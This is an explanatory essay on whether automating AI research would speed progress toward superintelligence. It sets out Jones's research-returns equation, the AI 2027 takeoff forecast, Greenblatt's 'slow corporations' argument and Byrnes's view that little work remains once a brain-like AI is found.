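# Cheap automated AI research: whether it makes later-stage engineering worthwhile, and whether most of the research effort comes late

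## The two questions and the model behind them

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Machines now do some of this design work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes companies in which AI systems already write most of the code.

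*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that capable machines may not lead to the explosion Good predicted if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short. How much faster AI would improve therefore depends on the work that remains, and two questions about that work are easy to confuse.

One question is whether cheap research labour would make later-stage engineering worthwhile. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis that goes into improving AI, whether people or AI systems do it. Later-stage engineering is the work that remains once an idea works: optimising, scaling, debugging, building data and training environments, and adapting a system to particular uses. Suppose an engineer could speed up one part of a training program and save 1% of a $10 million yearly computing bill.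 The job would take six months of the engineer's time, which costs the company $200,000. That is too much to spend to save $100,000 a year on software the company may soon replace, so nobody does the job. If an AI system could do it for $5,000, it would be worth doing.

Something like this already happens. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One participant from a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built alone.

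The other question is whether most of the research effort comes late. Suppose a programme aims at ten improvements of equal size. If each takes the same amount of work, the last one takes a tenth of the total. If the first takes one person-year (the work one skilled researcher does in a year) and each later one takes twice as much work as the one before, the ten together take 1,023 person-years, of which the last takes 512.

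Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Fifty separate savings of 1% would cut a computing bill by about 40%, which is worthwhile but less than one doubling of efficiency. And the expensive last tenth of a programme might consist largely of waiting for big experiments to finish, a wait that cheap labour would do little to shorten.

### From idea to adaptation

Toner and colleagues warn that there is little research on what AI development consists of, and no widely accepted account of it. The sequence described here is therefore rough. First, someone has an idea, such as a new way to adjust a model's settings during training. They test it in a small experiment on a model that is cheap to train. If it works, the team scales it up to larger models, where the gain may shrink or disappear. Engineers then optimise the method so that it is fast and stable across thousands of chips. Finally,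 the team adapts the model to particular uses with data and practice tasks from each field.

Coming up with an idea, designing the experiment and interpreting its results are research. Most of the work in scaling, optimisation and adaptation is engineering. The two overlap, because even the first small experiment needs code, and explaining why a large training run went wrong late in the process is research. Toner and colleagues divide the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write and monitor the experiments, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments.

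Their report also ranks the work roughly by how hard it looks to automate, from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. Much later-stage engineering is in the easier categories, so AI systems may take over a good part of the late work before they can take over the early thinking.

Adaptation is the most disputed stage. Some of the workshop's participants expected an AI system that could automate AI research to succeed at most other things too. Others expected it to need costly "last-mile" data for every new field. Byrnes (2025) goes further than either group in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that nobody will need to do such development work for a future kind of AI, since a single human brain design already handles industrial design, robot piloting and everything else people do.

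### Three senses of "back-loaded"

People who call AI research back-loaded can mean three different things.

**By calendar.** If research effort doubles every year, half of all the effort ever spent falls in the last year, three quarters in the last two years and seven eighths in the last three. This is true even if no step gets harder. Suppose every improvement in a field takes ten person-years, and researchers put in 10, 20, 40 and 80 person-years over four successive years. They make one, two, four and eight improvements, and more than half the effort falls in the final year.

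Research effort comes late **by step** when each equal improvement takes more effort than the one before. "Equal" normally means equal in proportion, such as another doubling of efficiency. This can happen even if effort isn't concentrated in recent years. For example, if a team of one hundred people works for twenty years and finds fewer improvements each year, it spends a twentieth of its total effort each year, but the effort per improvement keeps rising.

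Research effort comes late **by what remains** if most of the total effort lies after human-level AI, on the way to a stated end point such as superintelligence, meaning AI much better and faster than people in essentially all intellectual work. We can't tell whether this is true from records of past effort. In the field where each improvement takes ten person-years, researchers have spent 150 person-years so far. Another 10 person-years remain if the goal is one improvement away, and 10,000 if it is a thousand improvements away. The history is the same in both cases, including the concentration of effort in the later years.

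Forecasts of the remaining work differ this widely. Byrnes guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate the first impressive results of a new kind of AI from superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which he reads as putting the figure in the millions.

### Jones's growth equation

Most formal work on these questions starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain productivity in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that researchers have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine, and they apply it to software themselves. In the notation now common for AI, it reads:

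dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues state that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings. The left side of the equation, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour at a given moment, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is.

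The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate and obstruct one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises, which economists call "fishing out". Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

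(1/A) dA/dt = δ L^λ / A^β

The equation now divides research effort by difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar relation in words in 2014, calling the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". If β is 0, each doubling of efficiency takes a team of fixed size the same amount of time. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the previous one. Any β above 0 makes research back-loaded by step.

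To keep the growth rate steady, the numerator must grow as fast as the denominator, so each time A doubles, L must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The inverse ratio, λ/β, is the returns to research effort, r. It equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, provided that input grows exponentially. The input has to be cumulative because, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, technology builds on all past effort, so doubling the workforce overnight does not immediately double the technology. If r is 2, steady growth needs 41% more researchers for each doubling of efficiency. If r is 1, it needs twice as many researchers as before, and if r is 0.5, four times as many.

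### When automated research accelerates

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Full automation changes this, because better software also enlarges the workforce. The usual way to write it is:

L = CA

C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and that a day of a researcher's work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That is enough for about 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert research ability would cost about as much to run as current ones do.

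Substituting CA for L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate rises with A if λ > β, because the exponent is then positive, and falls if λ < β. Progress therefore accelerates if and only if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. In terms of labour, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, while steady growth requires the workforce to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is less than 2 when r > 1.

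Invented values show how this works. Each row gives the length of one doubling of efficiency relative to the doubling before it.

| λ | β | r | Human team of fixed size | Automated researchers on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.87 times as long | 1.23 times as long |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.52 times as long | equally long |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.32 times as long | 0.87 times as long |

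In every row, improvements get harder and a fixed human team slows down. In the last row, the automated workforce speeds up anyway. If the first doubling there takes six months, the tenth takes the human team about six years and the automated researchers less than two months.

Papers use the letter r for different quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 for the last row of the table, where λ/β is 1.5. Both quantities have the same threshold of 1, since 1+λ−β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but other values of r are not comparable across papers.

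Much of the argument depends on the step L = CA, which is less secure than the algebra after it. Chan and colleagues point out that if A measures the efficiency of running models, doubling it directly doubles the number of AI researchers. If A instead measures the efficiency of training models, doubling it yields a more capable model, and the step then assumes that this gain in capability is worth as much as doubling the workforce, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by using a more general condition, which treats the strength of the link from efficiency to capability as something to measure. If doubling efficiency increased effective labour by only 41%, r would have to exceed 2 before progress accelerated.

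Other simplifications could make the model underestimate or overestimate progress. Ord observes that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and omits gains in intelligence, which makes it something of a lower bound. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats fixed compute as a conservative assumption, since compute will probably grow in practice. But the equation also leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, which may limit progress however many researchers there are.

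The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever. If it did, the equation, taken literally, would send A to infinity in finite time, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, so that acceleration forms the early part of an S-shaped curve. The acceleration could still last a long time. As an example of past acceleration, they cite the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings.

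When β is above 0, the equation already assumes that later steps are harder, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out rapid acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes them and still finds that the feedback from better AI may be strong enough to overcome them. To rule out rapid acceleration, a critic has to show that β is at least as large as λ, or that something outside the equation prevents it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for AI software is around 1, possibly slightly higher, so either outcome is possible.

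Even an exact value of r would not be enough to determine whether most of the research effort remains once AI reaches human level. For a team of constant size that starts from very low efficiency, the total effort needed to reach efficiency A is proportional to A^β. If superintelligence requires g times the efficiency of human-level AI, the share of the effort that comes after human level is 1 − g^(−β). If β is 0.5, that share is 29% when g is 2 and 90% when g is 100.

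## The view that late progress is hard but automated researchers can afford it

Even if most of the work lies ahead, a large enough automated workforce could finish it quickly. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who study the economics of takeoff, argue along these lines, as do the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the scenario *AI 2027*. They all accept that later steps take more research effort than earlier ones. *AI 2027* also holds that most of the total effort is still ahead when programming is first fully automated. It estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take humans more than a century of work, and expects AI systems to do that work in about a year.

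### Growing staff against growing difficulty

In their report for Forethought, a research organisation, Eth and Davidson illustrate this feedback with AI researchers writing papers. One researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to double its efficiency, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, the next two doublings take a month and a half and then just over a month. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next two take three months and then four and a half.

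Automation brings a one-off jump in the number of researchers before any of this feedback starts. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so a company that has finished training can run a great many copies on the same chips. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated this number at hundreds of thousands for the models of that time, and expected many millions within a few years. They guess that the jump alone might cut the doubling time for efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

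After such a jump, even slowing progress can produce a large improvement. In Forethought's example, r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in ten months. This ignores any efficiency lost by working in parallel. Eth and Davidson also warn that the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until running costs fell.

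### A century of work in a year

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate the remaining work directly. They define four milestones. A superhuman coder does the programming involved in AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above a typical colleague. The fourth milestone is superintelligence.

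For each stretch between milestones, they guess how long a human staff of fixed size would take on fixed hardware. They also guess by what factor AI systems at each milestone would speed up software progress. The last column of the table shows lower and upper bounds on the calendar time, calculated by dividing the human years by the speed-up at the end and at the start of the stretch, respectively.

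| Stretch | Human-only years (median) | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 2 to 10 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 4 weeks to 9 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 2.5 weeks to 4.5 months |

The human work grows almost fivefold from each stretch to the next. The speed-up grows at least as fast, so the longest stretch takes the least time. (The 4 years in the first row leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher already.)

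The 19 years come from a calculation by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They assume that about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, will have gone into AI by the time it matches a typical researcher at a leading company. Five more years at human pace would produce a superhuman researcher, bringing cumulative effort to 15 years, or 1.5 times as much. They define the next stretch as twice as long in logarithmic terms, so cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years of work. If the first step took 10 years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

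The speed-up of 25 for superhuman researchers is much smaller than the increase in labour. These systems would work 30 times faster than people and outnumber human researchers 30 to 1, giving 900 times as much labour before any allowance for their skill. From small informal surveys, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the extra speed would accelerate research only about 7-fold, because each researcher would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. They add a factor of 3 for the greater numbers and 2.5 for having everybody work at the level of the best, then reduce the total because near-identical copies share blind spots. When they instead multiplied together the effects of every way the systems might help, they got 417, which they rejected as too high.

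Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and they replaced the model in December 2025. Their 80% interval for the last stretch is 2.4 to one million human years. At the upper end, the work would still take 500 years even with a 2,000-fold speed-up.

### 1.6 million person-years in one month

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher in October 2027, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Steven Byrnes, who expects very little work to remain once the right kind of AI exists, calculated in an online exchange with the scenario's writers that these copies are equivalent to 18.8 million people. In a month they do about 1.6 million person-years of research, which would take a team of one hundred people nearly 16,000 years. Byrnes asked what so many researchers could be doing every day.

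The *AI 2027* side replied that Byrnes's total leaves out the inefficiency of working in parallel. The 330,000 copies make 3,300 teams of one hundred. If all those teams together advance only 50 times as fast as a single team, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results, the month amounts to 50 × 57 / 12, or about 240 years of work by one team of a hundred. That is about 24,000 person-years, 1/66 of Byrnes's figure.

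The whole difference comes from λ, the exponent that sets how much is gained by having more researchers work at the same time. The speed of 57 counts in full whatever the value of λ, since a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate their own work.

| λ | Worth of 3,300 teams, relative to one | Years of work by a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 15,700 |
| 0.7 | 290 | 1,380 |
| 0.48 | 50 | 240 |
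| 0.3 | 11 | 54 |

The reply corresponds to a λ of about 0.48. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, 30 times the copies give 3 times the progress, which implies a lower λ of about 0.32. So Byrnes's 1.6 million person-years measures how much labour the company would have, and we can infer little from it about how much research superintelligence requires.

The reply also gave a rough minimum for the research required. Frontier AI currently receives hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, person-years of relevant research a year, and the gap between importantly useful AI and superintelligence is probably larger than one year of current progress. Given diminishing returns, scarce compute and the inefficiency of parallel work, the requirement should be at least thousands of person-years, and likely much more. This is a guess based on other guesses, but it is much less extreme than a figure in the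 millions.

Much of the labour would go into getting more out of each experiment, because the company would still have only one month's compute in October, however many subjective years its researchers lived through. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. With abundant labour, an AI system could check each experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the answer is clear. Groups of researchers could debate the design beforehand and the meaning of the results afterwards. Others would work on theory, which needs few chips. Even so, according to the reply to Byrnes, a lot of this conceptual work would be wasted on dead ends, and most of the promising ideas would eventually need big experiments too.

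This partly explains why the person-year totals are so large. When compute is scarce and automated thought is nearly free, it makes sense to spend a hundred hours of thought to save one hour of chip time. A company of human researchers would never do this, yet a count of person-years gives those hundred hours the same weight as any others.

### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) make another argument, mostly Greenblatt's, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They ask how much less a company would achieve with fewer, slower researchers, and infer from the answer how much more it would achieve with more and faster ones. This avoids having to estimate the remaining work.

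*Slow corporations* describes three imaginary companies with the same total compute, counted in H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of today's frontier companies | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
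| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is easier to picture as a company that owns 10 million chips for one calendar year and runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed. The year feels like 50 years to those researchers, so it is as if they had a fiftieth of the chips for 50 years. SlowCorp is the reverse, with people who think so slowly that a year feels like a week. The figures for AutomatedCorp are close to those in *AI 2027*, so the two arguments share an assumption about how many researchers the chips can run.

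The argument first compares the two human companies. SlowCorp has about a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and no outstanding people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress, which would make its research at least ten times faster.

The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks similar to the first. Time again increases 50-fold and quality improves, but the staff grows 50-fold instead of fivefold. Greenblatt and Lifland made the second staff increase larger to allow for steeper losses from parallel work. A fivefold increase with λ at 0.7 and a 50-fold increase with λ at 0.3 each make progress about three times faster. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should also be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20. Anyone who expects automation to add little would have to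 say either that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or that something makes the two steps different.

Greenblatt finds it hard to see how diminishing returns could keep the company from making three years' worth of AI progress in one year if the multiplier is above 20.

### Whether the gain mirrors the loss

A loss from slower staff doesn't by itself imply an equal gain from faster staff. Suppose each improvement takes one day of thought followed by a one-day experiment, so a cycle lasts two days. If the staff think 50 times more slowly, a cycle takes 51 days and progress is about 25 times slower. If they think 50 times faster, a cycle takes just over a day and progress doesn't quite double.

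Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this asymmetry using a farm that grows wheat with land and water. Cutting the water to a hundredth would ruin the harvest, but supplying a hundred times as much would barely improve it. They respond by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have about the same amount of compute. The aliens could draw up the same three companies, and their NormalCorp would be our SlowCorp. Our own faster progress shows that the aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help. People who can't tell whether they are in the aliens' position should therefore expect similar gains from faster researchers.

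In the two-day example, the aliens take 51 days per cycle and would work 25 times faster if they thought at our speed. But a second 50-fold increase in thinking speed, from ours to AutomatedCorp's, would not quite double the pace. The alien argument works only if we don't know how the time is split between thought and experiment.

A company that spends sensibly gains about as much from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of chips, which suggests that neither input is greatly in excess. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. The compute available for research grew more than ten-million-fold from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom, to 2025. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that research works only within a narrow range of inputs. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times faster at any salary, so the way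 they currently divide their spending is weak evidence of what such people would be worth.

A reader objected that total compute is the wrong measure. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the number of those experiments matters more, and it rose far less than total compute because the largest runs grew too. Greenblatt answered that researchers probably learn more from small experiments than this implies. He added that a company could aim for a smaller final training run, so that many more of its experiments were near full size. He estimated that this would mean giving up about a thousandfold in training compute, or a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The reader thought this plausible, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to show any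 benefit.

Another commenter attacked the first step of the argument. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only one week, which is too short for an ordinary large training run. It would fail today partly because today's methods suit a very different ratio of people to chips. If the field had developed under SlowCorp's conditions, large training runs might finish in a day and software might handle much of the tuning that people do now. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp in that case, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much. The part of SlowCorp's handicap that comes from unsuitable methods has no matching benefit for AutomatedCorp, and Greenblatt's factor of ten may include a lot of that part.

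Duplicated work weakens the argument less. One commenter suggested that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred an estimated speed-up of 10 to one of 20. Greenblatt replied that even with λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to working about five times faster, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster. AutomatedCorp's advantage comes mostly from this speed, and the two-day example limits AutomatedCorp far more than SlowCorp.

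The thought experiment shifts the burden of proof to anyone who expects very fast researchers to add little. They need to explain why the returns to speed should run out near human speed, and the obvious possible reason is the wait for experiments. But the multiplier of 20 is based on a guess about a company nobody has ever run. Greenblatt himself says that a confident answer would need experiments that vary the amount of labour and measure the result.

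### A hundredfold workforce

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave a cautious version of the same view. The 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include Davidson and Eth, so the paper doesn't independently confirm that pair's earlier work.

The authors write that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvement would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Their estimate is based on the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task. At those rates, a 100-fold fall takes between eight months and just over two years. Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware,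 as they acknowledge, so better software alone would take longer.

Whether a workforce 100 times larger makes faster progress still depends on r. Once efficiency has risen 100-fold, keeping it growing at the old rate takes 10 times the original workforce if r = 2, 100 times if r = 1 and 10,000 times if r = 0.5. Comparing the expansion with seven decades of American science shows how fast the labour would arrive, but not whether it would be enough.

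Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, since central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are above 1, though the ranges around all three are wide and two of them extend below 1. They also list limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and long training runs as other things that could slow progress. They suggest that the gains could still be large, arguing that progress would slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers today or if they were ten times slower. This is the slow-corporations argument, and it has the same weakness. In the two-day example, researchers who thought ten times more slowly would make progress 5.5 times slower, but researchers who thought ten times faster would make it only 1.8 times faster.

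Their supplement lists reasons why r could be lower or higher than the estimates. Researchers measured r while compute was growing rapidly, so they may have credited people with gains that came from the added compute. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. The estimates may also undervalue gains in capability, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

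The whole method relies on growth equations that economists have checked against fields that improved by a few percent a year, with workforces that grew slowly. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, partly because some problems can only be solved one after another.

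## Whether most of the work comes before the first impressive system

Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and the others who expect automated researchers to make difficult late-stage progress feasible all assume that a lot of research still lies ahead, but Byrnes doesn't. He thinks large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting human-written text, will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that learns much as the human brain does, probably within 5 to 25 years. He thinks finding it will be hard, but estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would remain after its first impressive result. By that measure, research on this kind of AI would be heavily front-loaded.

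Byrnes calls a system "impressive" if it is clearly relevant to general intelligence, for example because it helps with AI research, opens up a huge new market or is just visibly intelligent. LLMs met that standard long ago, which makes it harder for a new approach to meet it, because the new approach will attract little attention or money until it does things LLMs can't. Byrnes expects that shortly before superintelligence, the new approach will look like probabilistic programming does today, a subfield with a few enthusiasts and niche products that nearly everyone else ignores. He estimates that going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence will take two years or less, and doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

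If he is right, automated research will have little effect on the speed of takeoff, because takeoff will be fast due to the remaining work being easy rather than an enormous workforce doing it. He argues that by the time the new AI is good at AI research, it will be good at everything else too, so its research would only shorten an already short period.

### A fairly simple core

Byrnes believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack, and he cites the human brain as evidence. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for the whole brain must fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and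 rocket ships, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. He also thinks AI built on such a core could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics chip, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training LLMs in 2022.

The brain proves that a general learner of modest size is possible, but it is weaker evidence that AI researchers haven't already found most of how to build one. One reader of Byrnes's essay cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader added that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard LLM design, perform about as well but no better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the alternatives might all share a limitation of the general approach.

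Byrnes also argues that LLMs reach human level at many things quickly by learning from what people have written, but have no obvious route past existing human knowledge. An AI that learns from scratch doesn't have this help, so whatever allows it to reach human-level understanding should take it further with more training and a trivial amount of extra research. He compares it to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He also cites children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and says an LLM trained on no grammatical text wouldn't do this. A reader pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which software agents trained together from scratch began to emit symbols with interpretable meanings. This suggests that brains aren't the only systems that can develop something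 like language without copying it.

Finally, Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name what would slow it down. He rules out more neurons, faster thought and copying because they all offer easy gains. He can't think of any other ingredient that the new AI could lack and still impress people, but whose absence would keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

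Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, suggested that the remaining work could be improving efficiency. The first version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. Reducing that to the brain's level would take a while. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, which would take a little over seven years at the rate that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2.

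Byrnes expects researchers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the approach still looks irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of work could shorten it. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers on how the brain works, which would become much more useful once someone understood the broad outline. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research.

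Byrnes's own figures make Greenblatt's intermediate stage look affordable. They imply that training the efficient version would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4. A version 1,000 times less efficient would therefore need one GPT-4-sized training run, which OpenAI could pay for in 2022. For Byrnes to be right, researchers have to find the efficient version before anyone thinks the inefficient one is worth scaling up. That could happen if the field stays as obscure as he expects, but this is an assumption about where companies will spend their money, and the simplicity of the brain doesn't support it.

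### Learning a job or engineering it

Byrnes expects the "development and integration" work of adapting AI to each use to disappear, rather than pass from people to AI systems. He expects a future AI to learn new jobs the way people learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot, which they get much better at within a few hours. For example, an AI that knew nothing about cryptocurrency would understand it better than any human expert after a day of reading and playing with the code.

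Greenblatt doubted that it matters much whether an AI picks up a skill through some general process of continual learning or other AIs build practice tasks and train it on them. Either way, the result is an AI that can do the job, much as school prepares people for work. For takeoff speed, it matters only whether the process is quick and cheap.

Byrnes replied with the example of an AI learning to run a restaurant. Someone who thinks in terms of LLMs would suggest training it on a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or building a "Sim Restaurant" for it to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever done either. Collecting the data may be slow or expensive, and is impossible if nobody recorded it. Byrnes accepted that if this kind of development were always possible, and about as quick and cheap as a fast human learner, its exact form wouldn't matter much for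 takeoff.

Greenblatt thought running a restaurant was easy enough that a generally capable AI probably wouldn't need any of this. But on hard tasks, he thinks even people would benefit from building training material for themselves, and that they do too little of it. AI systems have a stronger reason to do it because they can "learn once, deploy many". Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to prepare exercises that make a restaurant run 1% better. That wouldn't be worth it for an owner with one restaurant, but an AI that runs 10,000 restaurants would get the 1% improvement in all of them.

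Byrnes is talking about the engineering AI will need, while Greenblatt is mostly talking about the engineering that will be worth doing. A general learner could remove the need to engineer each skill and still leave plenty of worthwhile engineering. Optional work, such as making restaurants run better, wouldn't count towards the 0 to 30 person-years because superintelligence doesn't depend on it. The dispute matters for the remaining effort only if the first impressive systems still learn so poorly that someone has to build data and practice tasks for the skills AI research requires. Greenblatt suspected that their real disagreement was over how much AI systems will be able to learn from limited data at each stage of automation.

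### Worse versions first

The usual argument for a gradual takeoff comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. He writes that "before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have AI which is merely very ...", and argues that this weaker AI will already transform the world. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

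Part of the argument is that if it makes sense to raise a certain sum for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it made sense to raise half as much for one that would only transform it, and to collect the profits in the meantime. Another part is that if the ability to learn anything is as valuable as Byrnes thinks, designers will accept high costs and low speed to get it early, so the first general systems should be slow, expensive and weak.

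Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for a sudden takeoff since the 1990s, responded in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He didn't deny that worse versions come first, but he argued that they might come only slightly earlier or do nothing that anyone cares about. He said that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier." He also said that nobody released a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got a tenth of its transactions.

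The nuclear example shows how a small difference in design can produce a large difference in output. In a pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If the number of neutrons is multiplied by 0.999 each generation, about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, whereas if it is multiplied by 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. The growth is sudden only because a generation of neutrons passes in a fraction of a second. If a generation took a month, as one round of AI research might, doubling at the same rate per generation would take 58 years. So for progress to be fast after a threshold is crossed, the rounds also have to be short, or each one has to bring a large gain.

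Yudkowsky's main evidence is that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain as people but far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano's explanation is that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. People building AI will try to make it useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily than it did in our ancestors. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a brain produced an enormous gain in generality, so such changes exist. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an online discussion, accepts this but raises the question of whether AI developers would miss such changes. Developers who try every easy modification they can think of are unlikely to overlook one that good for long, at least in a system they are already working on.

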